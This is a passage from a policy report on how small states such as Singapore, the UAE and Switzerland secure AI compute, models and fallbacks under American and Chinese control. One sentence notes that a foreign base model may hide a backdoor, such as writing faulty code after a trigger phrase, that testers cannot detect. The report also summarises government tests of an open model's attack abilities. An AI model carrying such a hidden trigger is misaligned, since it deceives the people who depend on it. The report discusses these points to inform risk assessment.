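| Clusters of the nine cloud providers, by location | 20% | 17% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| The same clusters, by operator | 66% | 30% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre power for AI planned for 2030, by location | 73% | 5% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) |

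The 71% belongs to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The Chinese ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. The 2030 forecast relies on companies' public plans, so it probably understates China too. Correcting for this would not change the position of a small state, which has to get its chips from American companies or settle for far fewer Chinese ones.

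### Foreign law in a local data centre

Singapore's government makes the law on its territory, so it can inspect a data centre, tax it or cut off its electricity. But other governments also make laws for their own companies, wherever those companies work. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes two of these laws. The American CLOUD Act obliges American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to help the state's intelligence work, including in other countries. American export rules also still apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States, so a company in Singapore may need an American licence to resell it.

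When the two governments disagree, the operator has to break one country's law or leave. Most large operators earn far more at home than in any small state, so their home government usually has the stronger threat.

Companies may also apply foreign sanctions that the host country has not adopted. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake. India had not adopted them, but Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

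Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about depending on foreign providers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. Local staff and locally held encryption keys make it much harder for a foreign court to read the data in a data centre, but the centre still needs the vendor's updates and, every few years, new chips.

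Full control over computing power would be expensive. Singapore's government runs its own cloud together with commercial providers. Oxford Economics, a consultancy cited in Techgoondu's *With global uncertainty, AI sovereignty bubbles up as a priority in Asia-Pacific* (2026), estimates that overly strict sovereignty rules would cost Singapore 3.2% of its economy by 2035. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "overly strict", and it leaves out the value of being able to keep operating if access were cut off.

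### What a million agents would need

A state that wants to rely on automated labour has to know how much compute that labour needs. A country running a million AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need 50,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 75 megawatts.

Better figures now exist for most of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million Blackwell chips, the company's main AI chips at the end of 2025, could run a large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. The speed depends mostly on how much text the model reads before it writes. A chip produces about 5,900 tokens a second if the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, but only about 150 if it reads 128,000.

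The power figure also needs correcting. A rack of 72 of the newer Blackwell chips draws up to about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Singapore now requires new data centres to be efficient enough that cooling and other overheads add at most a quarter, which brings the total to about 2.4 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the cost of owning and running such a chip at $2.65 an hour.

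| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Chips for a million agents | Power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,500 | 20 MW | $0.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 28,300 | 68 MW | $0.7 billion |
| 128,000 | 340,000 | 816 MW | $7.9 billion |

The original guess of 75 megawatts is close to the middle row, but the highest figure in the table is forty times the lowest. Agents tend towards the bottom of the table because at every step they reread their instructions, their files and the results of earlier steps. The figure in the bottom row is probably too high, though. Epoch AI's model includes two common ways of saving compute but not the reuse of text that the chips have already processed, and agents mostly read text they have read before.

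An agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day on average. It also reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million from a leading American model. If each agent wrote only as much as a Meta employee uses, the agents would need about 6,600 chips and 16 megawatts in the middle case.

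The number of chips a state needs depends on how fast its agents work as well as how much they write. A chip serves many users at once, and the faster it answers each one, the fewer it can serve together. SemiAnalysis measured this on a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. At 25 tokens a second per user, each of the newer chips wrote about 800 tokens a second in total. At 50 tokens a second per user, each wrote only about 105, a figure SemiAnalysis treats as a rough indication. A million agents at 50 tokens a second would therefore need about 480,000 chips, while two million agents at half that speed would produce the same amount of text with about 62,000. A small state with little electricity to spare would do better to run many slow agents than a few fast ones wherever the work can wait.

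Singapore has more than 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so the middle case in the table would use about 5% of it and the bottom case 58%. Nearly all of that capacity is already in use, much of it by companies that serve the rest of Asia. The bottom case would use about an eighth as much electricity as the whole country does on average.

The ASPIRE 2A+ machine at Singapore's national supercomputing centre has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, an older type with about 40% of the memory speed of a Blackwell. In the middle case, it could run fewer than 5,000 agents, and only if researchers stopped using it for climate models and medical software. The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The machine has about 1/53,000 of that total, although Singapore has about 1/1,300 of the world's population.

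These figures will change quickly. According to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, Nvidia measured up to 30 times more agent work per megawatt on its next system, Vera Rubin, than on the newer Blackwells. SemiAnalysis had yet to review these early results. If that gain held in general, 816 megawatts would shrink to about 27. But people may also use more AI. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. It expects shortages to raise the price of frontier models and ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

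### Chips, capital, land, power and cooling

The middle case needs less than 1% of the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025, but a small state has to wait for them behind customers that order hundreds of thousands at a time.

Singapore could easily afford $0.7 billion a year, but the same sum would be more than 3% of Jamaica's GDP, and Jamaica would still need the electricity, engineers and fibre connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these physical limits are now the main constraint, and that regions with weak grids or little water face barriers however good their software is.

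Singapore's tightest constraints are power, land and cooling. It has little room for solar panels or wind turbines to replace the gas it imports. A data centre in Finland can cool its chips with outside air for most of the year, but Singapore is hot and humid all year. The government therefore published a standard in 2023 for running data centres at 26°C or more, and estimates that each extra degree saves 2% to 5% of cooling energy.

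### How Singapore allocates its capacity

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. In 2020, existing data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The pause lasted until 2022, when the government began awarding capacity through competitions that judged applicants on efficiency and on what they would bring to the economy.

In 2023 the Singapore government awarded about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity to Microsoft, the American company Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a joint bid by Australia's AirTrunk and ByteDance. No Singaporean operator won a share. In a 2024 plan, the government promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200 of them. Applicants have to get at least half their power from approved green sources. In May 2026 the government was still assessing bids on strategic, economic,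 technical and environmental grounds. It has also set aside land on Jurong Island, an industrial zone, for a data centre park of up to 700 megawatts.

The capacity awarded in each new competition could cover the middle case two or three times over, but the winners will decide whom to serve. If they rent most of their chips to clients in Jakarta or Sydney, Singapore gets investment, tax revenue and jobs, but its own firms get no more compute than they could rent elsewhere.

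Singapore's government has mostly chosen to pay for the use of computing power and leave control of it to others. It spends S$150 million on an initiative that gives local companies cloud credits, AI tools and advice from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. More than 350 companies have joined. Amazon will have invested S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029. The computing power the state controls is for research. ASPIRE 2B, a new supercomputer due to be deployed from 2026, will be part of a system that also uses commercial clouds and partner centres abroad.

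Singapore's pause on new data centres pushed a lot of construction across the border. Johor, the Malaysian state at the other end of the causeway, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300, counting sites planned or under construction. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, has a smaller cluster. DayOne, which began as the international arm of GDS, has its headquarters in Singapore and data centres in Johor and Batam.

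Chips in Johor are nearly as good for a Singaporean bank as chips at home, because a signal takes a millisecond or two to get there. But the Singaporean government can't order a data centre in Johor to keep running. Malaysia can raise the data centre's electricity price or ration its water, and in late 2025 Johor stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. If the operator is American, the bank's service depends on the governments of Singapore, Malaysia and the United States.

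### American chip rules

The United States has changed its rules several times on which countries may buy advanced chips. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement from China to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, because it feared buyers there would pass the chips on to China. Singapore was not on the list, so its companies could buy them without a licence unless they had a Chinese parent company.

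In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion framework, which sorted the whole world into three tiers:

- The top tier contained the United States and 18 close partners, including the Netherlands and Taiwan. Their companies could buy almost without limit.
- The middle tier contained most other countries, among them Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia and the Emirates. Each could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with the United States.
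- The bottom tier contained countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. They could buy none.

The cap would have been a real limit for Singapore. A Blackwell counted as about 2.5 H100s, so 50,000 H100-equivalents allowed about 20,000 Blackwells. By the estimates above, that is enough for about 700,000 agents in the middle case and 59,000 in the long-reading case.

American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build in middle-tier countries, and their chips did not count towards the cap. Microsoft could therefore have brought in chips for a Singaporean data centre even if Singtel had used up its quota. The framework let Singapore host and use compute fairly freely but limited how much it could control.

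The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes US policy since then as erratic. The administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress has worked on a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are.

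The November 2026 licence rule restores the framework's main feature, favouring American companies in Singapore over Singaporean ones. A data centre takes two years or more to build, but the rules for Singapore changed three times in the 22 months to November 2026.

A chip ban works more slowly than the June 2026 model order, which stopped the service within hours. Chips that a Singaporean company already owns keep working for years, but the company falls behind. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that could buy no more chips would have about 30% of its former share of world compute after one year and about 9% after two.

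Chinese chips are a poor fallback for American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. A small state that loses access to American models can turn to good Chinese ones, but if it loses access to American chips, it will find very few others for sale. In May 2025, Malaysia announced that Huawei servers would power its national AI system. It quickly retracted the plan under American pressure, according to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025).

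### The server case

Singapore attracts American attention partly because so much trade passes through it. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Most of the difference is innocent, because multinational companies often handle their purchasing from Singapore, but billing in one country and shipping to another also makes it hard to see where chips end up.

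In February 2025 Singaporean police raided 22 locations, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. They accused two Singaporeans of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and a Chinese national of a similar deception in 2023. K. Shanmugam, then the law and home affairs minister, said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips. Singaporean companies had then sent them to Malaysia, and investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. The servers were worth about US$390 million. In mid-2025 the court adjourned the case while police waited for information from abroad.

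The prosecutors used Singapore's own fraud law, which makes it a crime to lie to a supplier regardless of what the buyer does with the goods. Singapore has no duty to enforce another country's export rules, and its government has said so. Prosecuting the fraud allowed Singapore to act against diversion without adopting American law or American definitions of who may have a chip.

Trade data suggest that the problem was much larger than one case. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though differences in how the two countries record trade may explain part of it. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American chips. Neither the Singaporean prosecutions nor any later enforcement kept Singapore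 off the November list. The American government decides whether a small state's enforcement against smuggling is sufficient.

### Chips for alignment in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates shows what a small state may have to give up for access to chips. It has about 11 million people, plenty of gas and solar power, and some of the world's largest state investment funds. Until 2023 its main AI company, G42, worked closely with Chinese suppliers, which worried American officials.

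G42 then began removing its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Dale reports that the American government supported the deal because it removed Huawei's influence. In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May, two days after his administration withdrew the diffusion framework and its caps. The two governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than three times that of all Singapore's data centres. G42 is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies.

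The campus would bring half a million new chips a year to the UAE, but only 100,000 of them would belong to an Emirati company, and even those need American licences. The Commerce Department first approved a large purchase by G42 in November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, with security and reporting conditions. Still, by the middle estimate above, 100,000 chips a year would run about 3.5 million agents, in a country with little more than a million citizens.

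The Emirates had a better outside option than most small states. David Sacks, then a White House official, defended the Gulf deals by arguing that China would step in if the United States did not. Huawei could not have supplied half a million comparable chips, so the threat of turning to China was weaker than he suggested, but American officials acted as if it mattered. The Emirates also had money and electricity, which American developers were short of.

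In exchange, the Emirates gave up most of its freedom to use Chinese suppliers, and the more it builds around American chips and software, the more it would cost to switch back. Much of what it plans to build is also in a dangerous region. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran probably would not stop global compute growth, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

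## Sovereign AI programmes and open-weight fallbacks

The Emirates host American chips and run American models on them, but they have also been training their own models since before the campus deal. Switzerland and Singapore have trained their own too. Governments call such projects sovereign AI, meaning policies that give a state control over some layer of the AI it uses. It matters which layer a programme covers, because controlling one layer can cost a thousand times as much as controlling another and protects against a different danger.

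### Degrees of control

A government controls data and law if it decides where sensitive records may go and can audit the systems that handle them. It controls inference if it runs trained models on machines that no foreign company operates. It can also train a foreign open-weight model further on local material, train a smaller model from scratch or, most ambitiously, train a frontier model.

| What the state controls | Rough cost | Risk it removes | What the state still needs from abroad |
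|---|---|---|---|
| Data and law | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | Models and the machines that run them |
| Inference | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a hosted model | Published weights, and new chips every few years |
| An adapted model | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect of local languages and needs | The next version of the base model |
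| A medium-sized model trained from scratch | About $10 million of computing, plus staff and data | Unwanted content or legal trouble from a foreign base | Chips |
| Frontier training | Billions of dollars a year | Falling behind the best models | Chips and the machines that make them |

The costs for data and law, inference and adapted models are order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski. The two also add tens of millions of dollars a year for people who can test, adapt and operate models, without whom none of the rest works.

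Their figure for inference is about right for a government's own work. At $2.65 an hour, a newer Blackwell chip costs about $23,000 a year, so $50 million a year pays for about 2,150 chips. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, these could run about 76,000 agents on Kimi K2.6, roughly one for each of the 73,000 Singaporean officers who use Pair. The same budget would be far too small for a whole economy, since a million agents cost $0.7 billion a year.

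Control of data and law probably removes less risk than the table suggests, because the US CLOUD Act still applies to American providers in Singapore.

The cost of training a model from scratch can be estimated from Apertus, the largest Swiss model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run needs about 4.4 million chip-hours. That costs about $9 million at $2 an hour, a common rental price in 2025. Failed runs, data and salaries add to this. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a determined state can afford to build a model as capable as older ones.

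Frontier training is beyond the means of any small state. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. That power estimate fits older chips, and the same number of newer Blackwells would draw about 240 megawatts in Singapore. This cluster is also only the minimum. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion over several years, more than Singapore's economy produces in one year.

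### What small states have built

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of South-East Asia. It trained the first version from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It adapted the second from Meta's Llama 3, and the third from Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that it then moved to Qwen, with technical support from Alibaba. The switch was only partial, since AI Singapore also built a version 4 on Gemma 3 and trained it on Google's cloud, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists four base models, including Llama and the Swiss Apertus. Version 4.5, from May 2026, again has both a Gemma variant and a Qwen one,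 AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026).

Through all these changes, AI Singapore has kept SEA-HELM, its test of how well a model handles regional languages, and its collection of regional text. These let it move to whichever base model is best, or least risky, in a given year.

The SEA-LION programme is cheap. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025) puts the budget at S$70 million, which also pays for a second national model, MERaLiON. If half went to SEA-LION, each of its six numbered releases cost about US$4.5 million, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. Almost all of that went on people and data rather than computing. Alibaba trained the Qwen base on 36 trillion tokens, and the collaboration added 100 billion in South-East Asian languages. Passing those through a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 13,000 chip-hours, or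 less than $30,000.

Alibaba Cloud announced that the Qwen version of SEA-LION ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Alibaba supplied the base model and AI Singapore ran the test, so neither is a neutral judge. Tan said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model. Businesses and non-profits in the region use it, and the Indonesian company GoTo built its Sahabat-AI models on it. Pair, by contrast, began on OpenAI's models.

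Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus model from scratch. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code, so that anyone can check what went into it. The chips came from Nvidia, but they are in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, none of which had to leave the canton's control. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but it was good enough for this work and got better results than Meta's Llama Scout, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

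In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in the United Arab Emirates, released Falcon 40B and then Falcon 180B, which were among the strongest open models of their time. Training Falcon 180B took about 7 million chip-hours on Amazon's cloud, which may have cost $7 million to $14 million. The institute's later Falcon models are smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, and that December the university released a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Even so, Abu Dhabi's public services app runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

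Estonian has only about 1.1 million speakers. In 2024 researchers at the University of Tartu adapted a small version of Llama 2 to the language with 5 billion tokens of text, most of it Estonian. By the same arithmetic as above, the computing would cost about $300. Meta released Llama 3 within weeks, which left the Estonian model on an outdated base. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, worked with OpenAI instead. About 40 volunteers helped improve GPT-4's Icelandic, which benefited everyone who used the model, but Iceland has no copy to fall back on.

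CNAS keeps the fullest count of sovereign AI programmes, the Sovereign AI Index. In April 2026, about 70% of the projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes the August update, in which the index covered 184 projects and the share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31% to 37%. So about half of all projects still involve an American company. The index does not separate partners that could stop a project, such as a firm that runs its cloud, from those that could not, such as a firm that has already delivered its servers.

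The index also shows a growing wish for independence in models. About 40% of model projects now train their models from scratch, which CNAS attributes to fear of losing foreign suppliers. All these models are far behind the frontier, and two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

### What comes with a foreign base

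The Qwen version of SEA-LION was trained on 360 times as much text from Alibaba as regional text, so most of its knowledge and habits come from Alibaba's choices. William Tjhi, who heads AI at AI Singapore, says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that the world's models reflect the views of America's West Coast and of China.

This becomes political when the subject is disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how GPT-4 called the Dokdo islands disputed between South Korea and Japan. That answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and spurred work on Korean models. A model for Vietnam and the Philippines has to answer questions about the South China Sea, where both countries contest China's claims. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold official values, so a model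 built on a Chinese base model may lean towards Beijing's answers. AI Singapore can correct the answers it checks, but it can't anticipate every such question.

The tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments a model reads, also comes with the base model. If it splits a Thai sentence into three times as many pieces as the English equivalent, the Thai sentence costs three times as much to process. Tjhi chose Gemma partly because its tokenizer handles the region's languages better.

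A base model may also contain behaviour that its developer put there on purpose, such as writing faulty code after a particular phrase, and testers have no reliable way to find it. Running the model offline on a state's own machines stops it from leaking data but does not make its answers correct.

### Keeping a model in reserve

Singapore could use an open model in daily work, keep one as insurance, or do both. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on one ordinary disk. Moonshot published it under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A government would benefit from having its lawyers read the terms before an emergency.

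Running the model is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked chips. Five newer Blackwell chips have enough memory for the parameters, but each user's text also takes up memory, and spreading the work over more chips makes the answers faster. At the rate used above, 64 chips cost about $1.5 million a year. A ministry could manage with one such group and a spare. SEA-LION's Qwen version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, but it is much weaker.

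Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping the fallback model's weights on local disks, with enough chips to serve them, because a foreign hosting service can be shut down as easily as a developer can close an account. They also advise organisations to practise switching to the fallback regularly. Instructions written for one model often work badly with another, and a hospital should find such problems before an emergency.

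Whether an idle reserve is worth its price depends on how long a cut-off would last. Suppose Pair saves each of its 73,000 users half an hour, worth $20, each working day. Losing it for 12 working days, about as long as the June order lasted, would cost $17.5 million, even if officers had no other model. Losing it for half a year would cost about $180 million. An idle reserve costing $50 million a year would pay for itself only if the government expected a half-year cut-off every three or four years.

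Idle chips are therefore poor insurance for office work. Buying chips makes more sense if the state uses them every day for files too confidential for a foreign server, because it then pays only for the extra capacity it needs in a crisis. It could also take over machines that normally do other work. For example, Singapore's research supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, has enough memory for several copies of Kimi K3. New chips for a reserve may be hard to get because of the American licence requirement for Singapore, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November.

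Stored weights also lose value with time. In the earlier example, where the value of the best model doubles every year, an open model six months behind is worth 71% as much. If developers stopped publishing new open models, that model would be worth 35% as much as the best one after a year and 18% after two years. A stock of weights can cover a dispute that lasts months, but it would slowly become obsolete after a permanent break.

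### How far open models trail

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index of many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out in June. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Private tests are probably the better guide to a bank's own work, which developers have not seen either.

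In cyber security, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, is 6 to 7 months. About half a year is a fair summary for most purposes.

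The British and American governments' AI testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. The first gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measured how far it could turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest closed models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

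The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, which made them stronger than the versions customers can buy. The simulated network had no defenders, and the agencies call their results preliminary. The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a ministry that adopts it has to add its own controls.

The gap matters much less for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that increased Anthropic's revenue. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published itself, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Open models also tend to be cheaper. The British institute paid about $85 for one run of its network attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6,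 and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

### Washington and Chinese open models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and American officials have looked for ways to limit their use. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that a December 2025 defence law bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Chinese AI. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a panel of agencies had approved adding the developer DeepSeek to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before supplying it. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

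Kimi K3 revived the US debate over banning Chinese AI models in July. Officials considered public warnings about security and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. American companies were divided. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter from an association of start-ups and a joint statement by Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in favour of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied officials about the Chinese ones.

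Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States had no general ban as of mid-October. But the Senate's draft of the next defence law would bar the Pentagon from using models by Alibaba, Moonshot and eight other developers, as well as any "derivative models" adapted from them. The Qwen version of SEA-LION would probably count as a derivative model, but the Gemma version would not. A Singaporean company that hopes to sell software to the American military would have to choose accordingly, which it can do because AI Singapore maintains both versions.

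None of these proposals would stop a Singaporean hospital from running Qwen on its own machines. The pressure could still reach it indirectly, since American companies run many of Singapore's data centres and most people download open models from Hugging Face, another American company. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state's closed American model and its open Chinese fallback could both be subject to the same government.

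Beijing could also cut off the supply of new Chinese models by telling its companies to stop publishing weights. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its new defences reduce the reasoning text that others can extract from its models by 90% to 99%, which makes distillation harder. In November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both these measures and tighter chip rules. If this pressure slows them down, the half-year lag will grow.

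American companies may fill part of the gap. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, released an open model called Beam in October. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Beam does about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests. That puts it a few months behind the best Chinese open models, but a state wary of Chinese developers could use it as a fallback.

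### Objections and replies

Critics see much of this spending as a pursuit of prestige. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the investment that CNAS could trace, and national totals outside that group rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. A state that spends its budget on training a small general-purpose model usually ends up with a worse model than the open-weight ones it could download for free.

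The objection is strong against such general models but weak against adapted ones. SEA-LION costs little and serves languages that the large developers neglect, although a country can sometimes persuade a developer to support its language, as Iceland did. The skills may matter more than the model, because a team that has moved SEA-LION between several base models knows how to test, adapt and deploy a new one, and a government needs such people when a supplier disappears. Apertus has a different justification, since a court or a canton can inspect everything that went into it.

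Foreign vendors also market "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. Yew and colleagues argue that this lets the companies define what sovereignty means, and compare the deals with the oil concessions of the 20th-century Middle East, in which American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to land and controlled production while the host countries kept formal authority. A US government programme also offers other countries sovereign AI built on American technology, but Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services stay under American control.

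The comparison with oil is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, because the oil was in the host country's ground, while AI vendors bring their product with them. If anything, this puts the AI buyer in a worse position. Oil states eventually nationalised their fields and kept the oil, but a state that seized an American-run data centre would own chips that lose value every year and have nobody to sell it new ones. It could keep the knowledge it had gained, which is why Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much technology a vendor actually transfers. A contract that trains 200 local engineers is worth more than symbolic national ownership of the data centre.

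CNAS also points out that a national data centre only moves dependence from American clouds to American chips. But a chip ban takes effect much more slowly than a model cut-off, so the move gives the state time to negotiate or find another supplier.

That time is valuable in bargaining. In the earlier example, a state with two competing American suppliers got 187.5 from a service worth 200, and one order from Washington would have left it with 20. Suppose the state also keeps an open model six months behind the best, worth 142 at the rates above, and spends 20 to run it. The order would then leave it with 122, so it would lose 65.5 instead of 167.5. The fallback reduces the leverage of foreign governments, but it does not lower the price in ordinary years, because competition between the two suppliers already keeps it low.

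Satellite navigation is the best precedent for this argument. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the possibility of denial alone led Europe, a close ally, to build its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The United States at first objected to Galileo, but in 2004 it agreed with the European Union to make the two systems' signals compatible, and in 2007 it announced that future GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo's influence on these decisions is unclear, since the United States had stopped degrading the signal before Europe launched its first Galileo satellite.

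Galileo also shows how a fallback should work. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers switched to GPS. AI models are not yet that interchangeable, and an open model is out of date within a year, while a Galileo satellite is designed to last twelve. Galileo cost the European Union more than €10 billion, and no small state has built a satellite navigation system alone.

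## Defence and cyber security with a small population

A fallback model helps a small state when a foreign government threatens to withdraw a service. When the threat is an attack, the state's alternative to conceding is to fight, so how much it can refuse depends on how the fight would go and what the attacker would lose.

The bargaining formula carries over to this case. Suppose a larger neighbour demands something worth 100 to each side, such as control of a strait, and would win a war over it with probability *p*. The war would cost the neighbour *c*ₙ and the small state *c*ₛ. If the two split the gain from avoiding the war, the small state keeps

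100 × (1 − *p*) + (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / 2

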